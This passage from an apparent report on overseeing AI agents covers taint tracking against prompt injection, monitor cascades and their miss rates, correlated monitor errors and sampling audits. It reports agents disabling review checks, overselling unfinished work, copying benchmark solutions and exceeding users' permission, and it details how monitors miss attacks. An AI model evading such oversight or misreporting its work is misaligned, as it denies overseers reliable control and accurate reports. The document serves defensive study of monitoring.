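Kolluri and colleagues built an extension of FIDES called Prudentia, which gives the planner the labels and policies so that it can choose steps that comply. With GPT-5, Prudentia completed 72.7% of AgentDojo tasks without any human decision, compared with 57.1% for FIDES. An agent with no taint tracking completed 72.3%, but only if a person approved every consequential action. So with a capable enough model, the checks need not reduce the number of tasks completed.

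The extra planning makes tasks more expensive. Kolluri and colleagues estimate prices only for GPT-4o. With that model, a task cost 1.6 to 4.3 times as much with FIDES as with the simple rule, and 3.8 to 10.3 times as much with Prudentia. The most expensive group of tasks still averaged only 6.3 cents each, and the researchers had not tried to reduce the cost.

### Estimating what influenced an action

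Another way to limit over-tainting is to estimate which parts of the context actually influenced an action. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, present NeuroTaint, which examines the log of a session after it ends. For each sink, it looks for a connection to the untrusted sources that the agent read earlier:

1. It checks for a unique code that it added to the source's text when the agent read it.
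2. It looks for overlapping wording.
3. It compares the meaning of the source, and of individual passages in it, with the content of the action.
4. If it finds no match, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action if the source had contained neutral text.

The last step is to look for implicit flows. This takes less compute than rerunning the agent with the source changed, but it gives weaker evidence because the model only predicts what the agent would have done.

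NeuroTaint also saves labels with anything the agent writes to memory. In one scenario, an agent stored a confidential sales forecast and used it in a report days later. A system that discards labels at the end of each session would treat the forecast as new data.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios they built themselves. They designed half of the scenarios to contain a flow from an untrusted source to a sink. NeuroTaint found 187 of those 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. When they used FIDES as a detector, it found 108 flows and raised 106 false alarms. The comparison puts FIDES at a disadvantage because it is designed to block forbidden calls and deliberately treats any possible influence as real.

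NeuroTaint may raise more false alarms in ordinary use than it did in the paper's test. For "safe-control policies", the researchers required a similarity score of 0.95 before reporting a match in meaning, rather than the usual 0.60. If these policies applied to the harmless scenarios, as the name suggests, the higher threshold made false alarms less likely in a way that an organisation could not copy, because it would not know in advance which sessions were harmless.

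The detection rate also depended on the agent's model. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the scenarios in place of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, NeuroTaint found only 55% of the intended flows. This is partly because the stronger model stopped some attacks before they reached a sink, but the benchmark still counted those scenarios as containing a flow.

NeuroTaint offers no guarantee and blocks nothing, so it doesn't prevent attacks or reduce the number of tasks completed. An audit adds an average of 0.25 seconds per unit of execution, and each language model query uses about 457 tokens.

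Other systems decide which labels an action should carry by estimating how much each passage influenced it. *GIF* (2026) slightly changes the model's internal representation of each passage and measures how much the probabilities of the next output shift. If they barely shift, the passage has little influence. *Sightline* (2026) uses example sessions to set its threshold, aiming for a miss rate of 5%. On an agent running Qwen3-8B, a small open model, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels with a miss rate of 3.9% per session. No attack in its tests got past a policy against untrusted influence. But a system that removes labels based on estimates no longer guarantees that all untrusted influence is labeled, and an attacker could search for wording that the estimate misses.

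Costa and colleagues describe how Siddiqui and colleagues use the same idea more cautiously. The system estimates which messages influenced a response, then generates the response again from those messages alone. If the untrusted page is left out of the second run, its text cannot directly influence the new response, even if the estimate was wrong. A bad estimate mainly makes the answer less useful.

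### What is left for the overseer to decide

Taint analysis is meant to limit human review to cases where untrusted content flows into a sensitive action, called a sink. How much work this saves depends on how well the system keeps untrusted content out of the agent's context.

The example team's agents take 780 actions a day. Suppose one in ten of these, or 78, is a sink. Under the simple rule, with 5% of reads untrusted, about 58% of the steps in a 39-step session happen in a tainted context. If sinks are spread evenly through the sessions, 45 of the 78 need a decision. At 15 seconds each, that takes 11 minutes, compared with 20 for all 78. If agents send messages and run code mostly at the end, when 86% of sessions are tainted, 67 need a decision. Most of the time saved in this example comes from listing the sinks, which reduces 780 actions to 78 before the labels rule out any more.

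Kolluri and colleagues counted the human decisions that different agents needed on AgentDojo. These are their results with GPT-5:

| Agent | Tasks completed with no human decision | Tasks completed with unlimited decisions | Human decisions in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Simple taint rule | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
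| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia needed 86% fewer decisions than an agent that asked about every consequential action, but the benefit depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed 23.8 decisions and FIDES needed 7.8, although Prudentia completed slightly more tasks.

Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action that follows from it. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten tasks, each of which requires a consequential action. If the user endorses the email, the agent can carry out all ten tasks without needing ten separate approvals.

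One endorsement can take longer than ten approvals, because the user has to vouch for everything in the text, including anything hidden from view. Ten approvals at 15 seconds each take as long as reading about 600 words. For a longer document, endorsement saves time only if the agent will take many more actions or the user skims. A mistaken endorsement also does more damage than a mistaken approval, because it lets the document influence everything the agent does afterwards rather than allowing a single action.

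### When people approve too readily

Kolluri and colleagues counted decisions only in successful tasks with no attack, and assumed that a person would approve every request. They also assumed that a person would stop every attack that reached them. But someone who answers a long series of harmless requests may develop approval fatigue. If this person refused attacks only as often as Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands (13.6% of the time), about 86 of every 100 attacks that the system referred to them would go ahead.

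Reducing the number of requests may not solve this. Yan's participants approved a larger share of out-of-scope actions when they saw fewer prompts, although the experiment could not show that fewer prompts caused the increase. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a system that predicts a user's decisions to ask less often. If the user approves requests out of habit, a model that learns from those decisions may approve the same requests.

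An organisation can avoid relying on a tired reviewer by blocking all tainted calls to its most dangerous sinks. In the GPT-5 tests, refusing every request would have reduced the share of tasks Prudentia completed from 80.0% to 72.7%. That loss may be acceptable for payments or deletions. For other sinks, Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the request show the data's label and origin, which an attacker cannot alter, but they leave the design of such prompts to future work.

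### Who decides what to trust

Every guarantee in taint analysis depends on someone labelling the sources correctly. In *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024), for example, the configuration treats emails from co-workers as trusted and other emails as untrusted. This rule fails if a co-worker forwards a stranger's message or an attacker takes over a co-worker's account.

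Individual fields can be just as difficult to label. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious bank transaction. FIDES hid the transaction's untrusted description, but the agent saw the large amount, which was labeled trusted, and changed the password. No policy forbade the change. But in a real account, a stranger can send money and choose the amount, so an attacker could trigger the password change.

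Costa and colleagues also describe a more detailed label that lists everyone who could have written the data. When an agent combines two items, the result carries both lists. This makes it easier to examine the judgement about whether to trust the data. The label for a page that only the security team can edit would have a short list, while the label for an internal wiki page might list every employee.

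New tools create a similar problem because they often have no labels. Treating their results as untrusted leads to more requests, but trusting them may let an attacker through. *APPA* (2026) lets an organisation add labels gradually. FIDES, Prudentia and CaMeL also trust the tools themselves, so they do not protect against a malicious instruction in a tool's description.

### Corrupted conclusions that reach no sink

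Taint analysis is much less useful against corrupted conclusions, because an agent can mislead its user without using a sink. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless by default. In the email example above, hidden text could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, and FIDES would still send it. The researchers note that a stricter policy could require the message itself to be trusted, but then the agent couldn't send summaries of untrusted emails.

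A sample session from Kolluri and colleagues shows the same gap. A user asks for a link to reset a password, and the search finds two emails, one from the service's support address and one from a public email provider's domain. The agent opens the first email and completes the task without asking for endorsement, because it only plans to show the user a link. If the link had been fraudulent, the user would have received it from their own assistant, and the policy would not have triggered a warning.

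*SPA* (2026) closes part of this gap by treating the display of a result as a sink with its own policy. But a policy that required trusted data would block nearly every answer from an agent that does research on the web. A milder policy could show the answer with its label. The user would then know that the answer relied on outside material, but would still have to check whether it was right.

No sink policy would catch a mistake in a source labeled as trusted. Amazon's internal wiki page would probably have been labeled that way, and so would an outdated comment in a project's own code.

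## Using models to decide what people look at

Taint labels record where data came from, so they can't show whether a deletion goes beyond what the user asked for or whether an answer makes sense. A model can judge such things from the text. Automated triage uses these judgements to decide which actions or transcripts a person looks at.

### How a cascade works

Triage usually runs as a cascade, a series of checks in which each one passes on only the cases it can't settle. The cheapest checks come first:

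1. Fixed rules settle the obvious cases. For example, they can allow every file search and forbid every deletion in a live database.
2. A cheap filter, such as a model that answers only yes or no, flags anything in the remainder that might be harmful.
3. A slower model reasons about each flagged item and clears most of them.
4. A person decides the rest.

Suppose fixed rules settle three quarters of the example team's 780 actions a day, leaving 195 for the filter to check. At the rates Anthropic measured for auto mode, the filter would flag about 17 harmless actions a day. The slower model would clear all but about one of them, which would reach a person as a false alarm.

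Later stages can't catch harmful actions that an earlier stage misses. If the filter catches 93.4% of harmful actions and the slower model confirms 89% of those, the two together catch 83%. The filter should therefore err toward flagging too much, because a false alarm at that stage only leads to a second check.

The person who reviews alerts at the end of the cascade can also miss harmful actions. If the system blocks an action only after that person agrees with the alert, and the person recognises half of the harmful actions, the cascade stops only about 42% of harmful actions. Auto mode avoids this by blocking first and involving the user later.

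### The design of auto mode

Auto mode's fixed rules allow file reads, searches, project edits and anything that a user's own narrow rules permit. Auto mode suspends broad rules that would let an agent run arbitrary code, such as permission for every Python command. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of these broad rules is bound to be incomplete.

Two further layers check what the agent reads and what it does. A probe scans files, web pages and command output before they reach the agent. If some of the text looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the text still gets through, but the probe adds a warning to treat it with suspicion and go back to what the user asked for.

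The monitor judges actions in two stages. In the first, it is instructed to lean towards blocking, and it reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and outputs a single token, yes or no. If it decides to block, it receives the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully. Almost all of that input is already cached, so the second stage needs little computation beyond the reasoning.

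Under its instructions, the monitor treats any action the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user authorises it. More than 20 default rules describe what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation or turning off logging. An organisation can add its own rules and list the services it trusts.

When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry and doesn't interrupt anyone. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

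In March 2026, a session with no user present ended when it reached that limit. According to Anthropic's current product documentation, *Permission modes*, the agent now keeps working, though the blocked action still doesn't run. An organisation that runs agents overnight therefore can't rely on repeated blocks to bring in a person and needs its own alert.

Subagents need extra checks because, inside a subagent's session, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so any task would look authorised. The monitor judges the task before the main agent hands it over, then each of the subagent's actions, and finally the subagent's whole record before the main agent receives the results.

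### What the monitor gains and loses by not reading the content

Auto mode keeps misleading files and web pages from the monitor. It also withholds the agent's own messages, because an agent might give a persuasive but false reason for an action, such as claiming the user had already approved it.

Anthropic also tested giving the monitor other inputs. When the monitor received everything, it did worse on real harmful actions, perhaps because a long transcript is harder to read and contains the agent's own account of events. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

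There is also much less to process: in the simulated bug fix, about a twentieth of the session's tokens.

The monitor loses track of where information came from, as in the "cancel my job" example, and it can't detect most corrupted conclusions, such as a fix based on an outdated comment.

Anthropic has since given the monitor some context back, including the project's standing instructions. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, the harness also checks whether there is any and passes the result to the monitor. This check is a good way to restore context because the harness establishes the fact itself, so the monitor doesn't have to rely on the agent or a web page.

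The monitor also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". But it reads them from the transcript each time, so a limit can disappear when the harness replaces earlier messages with a summary. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
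|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work | False-positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but raised the miss rate for real cases to more than two and a half times its earlier level.

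Fifty-two cases are too few to fix the miss rate precisely. The 17% corresponds to nine misses. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate a range for a proportion, gives

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 9/52 and n = 52, this becomes (0.210 ± 0.109) ÷ 1.074, or roughly 9% to 30%. The monitor might miss one harmful action in eleven or nearly one in three.

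The interval covers only chance variation. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they don't include harmful actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had recognised the danger but interpreted the user's words too broadly, for example by treating "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but each change made the monitor worse overall. Users could often confirm in seconds whether they had given permission, so doubts about consent are good cases to send to a person.

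Error rates also depend heavily on the task. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the user's aim was clear but the scope or the risk was not. The system missed 81% of the harmful actions, partly because its fixed rules let edits inside the project through without sending them to the monitor. These edits made up 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something. Among the 160 actions it judged, the monitor missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

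Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to the workload. The miss rate was only 11% on the plainly dangerous commands that Anthropic showed its paid testers. A team that often gives its agents vague instructions should expect a rate closer to the one on ambiguous tasks, and should test the monitor on its own past sessions.

Auto mode has improved since March. Apollo Research, an AI safety testing company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the monitor more information about its surroundings, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the attacks were new to Anthropic, so the gain did not come only from learning the examples.

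In another test, the company Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode. All 720 attempts on each model failed. But only about one attempt in a thousand succeeded against recent Claude models with no permission checks, so most of the resistance came from the models rather than from auto mode. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that an attack from outside the test set succeeded in most of a small number of trials later that August.

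### Why most alerts about rare harms are false

Even a low false-positive rate produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. If b is the share of actions that are harmful, m the miss rate and f the false-positive rate, then

share of alerts that are real = b(1 − m) ÷ [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

The example team sends 195 actions a day to its monitor, or 48,750 in a year of 50 working weeks. The table applies auto mode's March error rates and assumes that every harmful action reaches the monitor.

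| Harmful actions a year | Alerts from the first stage alone | Share that are real | Alerts after both stages | Share that are real | Harmful actions missed by both stages together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4,186 | 1.1% | 236 | 18% | 8.5 |
| 12 | 4,154 | 0.3% | 205 | 5% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 4,145 | 0.02% | 196 | 0.4% | 0.2 |

The number of alerts barely changes as harm becomes rarer, because nearly all alerts come from harmless actions. Reviewers therefore can't conclude from steady alerts that the agents are misbehaving, or from mostly false alerts that the monitor is broken. If there were one harmful action a year, the false-positive rate would have to be about 235 times lower than 0.4% for half the alerts to be real.

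Triage still helps this team a great deal. With four or five alerts a week, a reviewer can spend several minutes on each and look at what the agent had read. Triage also helps with the rare-target effect. In the first row, real cases make up 18% of what the reviewer sees, compared with 0.1% of what the monitor judges. In the last row, a reviewer would see about 200 alerts for each real one and might well start dismissing them by habit.

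The team can choose a different balance for each kind of action. It might have a person review every payment the first stage flags, because there are few payments and missing a bad one is expensive, and use both stages for ordinary commands.

### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

OpenAI uses a model to monitor its employees' coding agents. As of March 2026, the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of the company's most capable models. It read whole transcripts, including the agent's reasoning and everything the agent had read and done, and covered more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic.

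This design can find problems that auto mode can't, such as a wrong conclusion drawn from an outdated page or reasoning that reveals an improper aim. But any hidden text that misled the agent also reaches the monitor and could mislead it too.

The monitor also works too late to prevent harm. According to IT Brief UK, the 30 minutes that OpenAI gives for the process covers the monitor's review after a session ends. Serious cases can reach a person's queue within that time, but the figure doesn't measure how soon anyone reads them.

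The system went through tens of millions of transcripts in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, according to IT Brief UK. That left people about seven alerts a day to review, many of them from employees testing the monitor. No real session reached the highest severity level.

If the total was 20 million transcripts, the monitor raised a moderate alert for one in 20,000. A false-positive rate of 0.4% per transcript would have produced about 80,000 alerts, or more than 500 a day. So a monitor can read at this scale without overwhelming its reviewers. But the low number of alerts is not evidence of accuracy, because a monitor that missed nearly everything would also raise few.

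OpenAI's evidence about missed sessions is that its monitor flagged every session employees had independently reported, as well as others they had not. This is an easy test because employees report only what they notice. Employees and the monitor could both miss a session with a subtly corrupted conclusion, and only a check of unflagged sessions would find it.

### Summaries and clusters

A monitor looks for what its instructions describe. An overseer may also want to know what the agents are doing in general, in case there is a problem nobody thought to describe. Some tools help with this by grouping similar sessions or actions, so that a person can examine a few from each group.

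Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described an early system that Anthropic built to study conversations with Claude:

1. A model extracts facts about each conversation, such as its topic. Programs count simpler things, such as the number of turns.
2. Another model turns each topic description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. A clustering algorithm groups descriptions whose embeddings are close together.
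4. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary.
5. The system arranges the groups in a hierarchy that a person can browse.

On 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category. An analysis of 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clusters can reveal patterns that no single transcript shows. Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules individually, but an investigation showed that the accounts were working together to produce spam.

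Clusters can also reveal a monitor's mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how worrying the conversations in each cluster were, then compared the ratings with how often Anthropic's existing safety filters had flagged them. The filters had wrongly flagged help with job applications and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A team could do the same with its agents' sessions to find kinds of work its monitor misjudges.

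Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it is not useful for finding a single serious case. One leaked password among 8,000 sessions would probably end up in a large group with an ordinary title.

*Hodoscope*, by Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), clusters individual actions and compares groups of agents. A model first summarises each action without the details of the task, so that the same behaviour in two projects is grouped together. The tool then highlights whatever one group of agents does more often than the others.

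Hodoscope, which orders agents' actions for human review, revealed that some agents on a coding benchmark called Commit0 were copying the original solution from the project's history. When the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, one model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%. Across three benchmarks, a reviewer following Hodoscope's order would reach the first confirmed problem within about four actions on average. Random sampling would take 6 to 91 actions, or 6 to 23 times as many, depending on the benchmark.

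Zhong and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.6 an example of this kind of copying. The model judged the action routine, and recognised the problem only after reading a report that described it. This is a good reason for people to explore clusters and then add what they find to the monitor's instructions. But Hodoscope depends on differences between groups, so it would have trouble with a fault that all of an organisation's agents share.

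Some tools avoid having a model read every step. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026), a report from a security company, describes a system that computes an embedding for each step. A language model then names each cluster of steps after reading only a sample from it, which makes it practical to cover millions of steps. People can also search the full text for tool names or error messages. Dar warns that long blocks of code can distort the clusters and that old categories may fit new behaviour badly.

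Summaries of single sessions help with runs that are too long for anyone to read in full. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that divides a run into labelled phases on a timeline. In the paper's example, agents working on a research task produced 13 million tokens, which would take a person about 680 hours to read. The timeline showed a lot of routine work and writing, and little sign of a sustained effort to come up with hypotheses.

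Every summary leaves something out, and a corrupted conclusion often depends on a detail that seems unimportant. In the simulated session, the summary "The agent fixed a login bug and the tests passed" would be accurate even if the agent had relied on an outdated comment. Tamkin and colleagues note that summaries can also misrepresent the text, omit what it only implies, or be grouped under labels that are too broad.

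Labels may also describe the wrong thing. Transect classifies subagents by the instructions they received, which may differ from what they did. In the research task, subagents produced 89% of the tokens.

An overseer can limit these losses by asking for particular facts instead of a general summary. A program can search the log and list the sources an agent read, their dates, and the recipients of any messages, without using a model. For everything else, each label should link to the steps it is based on, as Transect's labels do, so that a reviewer can check the original text.

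### Monitors that share the agent's blind spots

A common objection is that the monitor is a language model too. If the agent relies on an outdated page because it looks official, a similar model may make the same mistake. Some researchers also worry that a capable model with goals of its own might choose not to report a copy of itself. A weaker model is less likely to be capable of such scheming, but it may miss more. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70% across the models tested.

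Models judge their own work leniently in some conditions. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same actions in different settings. The models tended to rate an action as safer when it appeared as their own earlier message than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve a code change that had followed a prompt injection.

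The effect was very weak when the prompt only stated that the model had written the code. Asking an agent to check itself at the end of a session is therefore a poor safeguard, and a team should start the monitor in a new conversation even when the monitor and the agent use the same model. The team should also test the monitor on work the model has just produced, because Khullar and colleagues found much less bias with prepared examples.

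Starting a new conversation doesn't correct mistakes that come from a model's training. The usual response is to use several different models, as OpenAI does by running more than one monitor on each session. This helps more when the models make different mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is approximately

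k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)φ]

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes. However many models joined, it could never be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%.

Applied to monitors, the same correlation would remove much of the benefit of a second opinion. Suppose two monitors each miss 17% of harmful actions, and the system blocks an action if either one objects. If their errors were independent, both would miss 0.17², or 2.9%. With a correlation of 0.391, they would both miss

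0.17² + 0.391 × 0.17 × 0.83 = 8.4%

The second monitor would halve the misses rather than cut them to a sixth, and it could nearly double the false alarms. The correlation comes from a language task, so a team would need to measure its own monitors' errors to know how much it would gain from a second one.

Other studies found the same pattern in other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions, though some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more similar between models that are more accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors also become more similar as models become more capable, so the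 problem may get worse as monitors improve.

A cascade, in which a cheap model screens items and a larger model checks some of them, is also less useful when both models make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which a cheap model was confidently wrong about the quality of a text. Three language models judged the same cases and repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 were expected. This may be because all the models followed the written criteria and the human labels departed from them. Whatever the reason, a team would gain little by sending a larger model the items that a cheap filter had confidently cleared.

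Agreement between monitors is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Pilditch and colleagues point out that only a comparison with a known correct answer, usually an expert's, can show that they are.

Giving monitors different evidence may help more than using different models. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested this on payments to suppliers. Four small models each checked the payment separately against the invoice email, the company's own supplier record and the supplier's website, which made 12 monitors. An attacker who forged the invoice could mislead all four monitors that read it, but not the eight that read the other two sources.

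Zanolini compared rules that count approving monitors with a rule that requires approval from readers of at least two sources. At the same level of safety, the two-source rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best counting rule. The 12 models still had a worst-case weakness, because under one attack only readers of a single source approved correct payments. Adding a simple program that compares the payment with the supplier record, and that persuasive text cannot affect, removed this weakness for the attacks in the study.

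The method needs independent records to check against, which exist for payments but not for many research questions. At Amazon, a second model that read the same wiki page would probably have accepted the same advice, but one that compared the page with the current state of the system might have detected that the page was out of date.

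## Auditing by sample

A monitor's alerts show only what the monitor caught. To learn what it missed, people have to look at the work it let through, but there is usually far too much to read it all. In a sampling audit, they examine a random selection closely and use it to estimate how often something goes wrong in the rest.

An organisation can use such an estimate to check whether its agents are getting worse or whether its monitor works, but not to stop a particular harm. If agents take a million actions and an auditor checks 3,000, any given harmful action has a 0.3% chance of being in the sample, and it has already run by the time anyone reads it. In *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology*, a review that Google paid for, Barnett (2021) wrote that YouTube's sampling "measures the size of a problem rather than cures the problem".

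### Choosing what to count

Before drawing a sample, an auditor has to decide what counts as one item. Facebook (2019) said it measures rule-breaking content by views rather than posts, because content does harm by being seen and some posts get far more views than others. For agents, an item could be a passage the agent read, an action it took or a whole transcript. The table uses the example team's figures of 39 actions and 100,000 new tokens per session.

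| Unit | Time to review one | Time to review 3,000 | What a reviewer can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passage of 1,000 tokens | 3 minutes | 158 hours | Hidden instructions, some outdated statements |
| An action, compared with the instruction | 15 seconds | 12.5 hours | Most harmful actions |
| A whole transcript | 5.25 hours | 15,750 hours | Harmful actions and many corrupted conclusions |

One compromise is to pick an action at random and read the turns around it. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests that reading five turns before and after a moment of interest can be more useful than reading an entire transcript.

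Rates in different units, such as per action and per session, are not comparable. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the harmful ones are scattered at random, 3.8% of 39-action sessions contain at least one. If the harmful actions are clustered, fewer sessions contain one.

### How many items to review

Let p be the failure rate, meaning the share of items that contain a failure, and d the reviewer's detection rate. A reviewed item reveals a failure only if it contains one and the reviewer notices, which happens with probability pd. The chance that n independent items reveal nothing is (1 − pd)ⁿ. To see at least one failure with confidence c, the auditor needs that chance to be no more than 1 − c:

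(1 − pd)ⁿ = 1 − c

n = ln(1 − c) ÷ ln(1 − pd)

These are the sample sizes for 95% confidence:

| Failure rate | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer who notices half | Reviewer who notices 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 600 | 2,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 22,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 220,000 |

The 13.6% comes from a different task, in which Anthropic's testers judged commands during other work. An auditor with no agent waiting may do much better on plainly dangerous commands but may do worse on subtle errors. A team should measure its own auditors before relying on any column of the table.

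If the example team's agents take one harmful action every five working days, or one in every 3,900 actions, a perfect reviewer would need to check about 11,700 actions to be 95% sure of seeing one. At 15 seconds per action, that would take 49 hours, or about ten weeks at the team's rate of one hour of review a day.

Estimating the failure rate also takes a larger sample than finding one failure. When failures are rare and independent, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96/√k of the estimated rate, where k is the number of failures found. That margin is about 60% of the estimate with ten failures and 20% with 100. If one item in 1,000 is a failure, a reviewer who makes no mistakes would have to check about 100,000 items to find 100 failures.

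### What a clean sample leaves possible

Suppose a monitor passes a million actions, an auditor checks 3,000 of them at random, and all are harmless. The same formula gives the highest failure rate that fits this result. At 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is about −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Here it gives 3/3,000, or one in 1,000, so the monitor may have missed anywhere from none to 1,000 harmful actions. If the auditor notices only half of the failures, the upper limit doubles to 2,000.

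This makes it hard to prove that a monitor is good. Suppose the monitor also flagged 200 real failures. If it missed between 0 and 1,000 others, it caught between 17% and 100% of the total. To show that it caught at least 90%, the auditor would have to rule out more than 22 misses in the million. That would require checking about 135,000 items and finding no failures, with a reviewer who never overlooks one.

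Reading whole transcripts gives even looser limits. A reviewer who spends one hour a day can read about 48 of the example team's 5,000 sessions in a year. If all 48 were sound, up to 6% of sessions, or about 300, could still contain a corrupted conclusion.

Anthropic had to do a large review of this kind after finding that a setting had switched off both blocking and logging for its biological-weapons filters on some contractors' traffic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a model searched the chats and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the 378 exercise transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

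If 30 of the 378 transcripts are read and all are clean, nearly 40 in that group could still be bad. Reading flagged transcripts also can't show what the model overlooked. If staff had also read 3,000 unflagged chats and found nothing, there could still have been up to 133,000 missed cases, by the rule of three.

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* argues that what OpenAI and Anthropic publish doesn't let outsiders judge how well the companies monitor their own agents. It recommends that companies report the share of agent output they monitor and how many synthetic attacks get through every filter to a human reviewer. A random audit of unflagged transcripts would add evidence about real failures only if those failures were fairly common.

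### Failures that come in clusters

The usual sampling formulas assume that items are independent. But an agent's actions in the same session share an instruction, a set of files and often a mistake, so an auditor learns less from the twentieth action than from the first.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the items in a group are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than items from different groups, and 1 if they are identical. When an auditor takes m items from each group, the design effect is the factor by which the sample shrinks in value:

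design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose an auditor reviews 20 actions in each of 150 sessions, and the correlation between actions in the same session (ρ) is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3, or 6.7, so the 3,000 actions are equivalent to about 450 independent ones. If the auditor finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 150 at 95% confidence, or 6,700 failures per million actions.

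Spreading the sample over more sessions recovers most of the effective sample size lost to correlation within sessions. With two actions from each of 1,500 sessions, the design effect is 1.3, so the 3,000 actions are as informative as about 2,300 independent ones. The auditor then has to understand 1,500 instructions instead of 150. The correlation of 0.3 is illustrative, but a team can estimate its own from earlier audits once it has found enough failures.

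Clusters can be larger than a session. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 study by the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. Some were Transluce's own, and the rest came from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public dataset of sessions from hundreds of users. Transluce looked for two behaviours. In monitor evasion, the agent weakens a review process without permission, for example by turning off a check that blocks its code. In overselling, it tells the user that work is more complete or better tested than the evidence supports.

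Transluce wrote a detailed rubric for each behaviour, tried it on 100 random sessions, checked by hand the cases marked severe, and revised the rubric. Claude Opus 5 then judged the transcripts. A case was severe if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching a live product. To limit false accusations, Transluce had a second model argue against severe verdicts and decide whether to overturn them.

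| Source of sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own work | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

If the sessions were independent, the 1.9% rate would have a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. But one user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor-evasion cases, possibly because that user's instructions contained explicit review rules for the agent to break. Without that user, the rate would be about 1%, unless the same person also contributed a large share of the sessions. An auditor can account for this clustering by treating each user's sessions as a group when calculating the margin of error.

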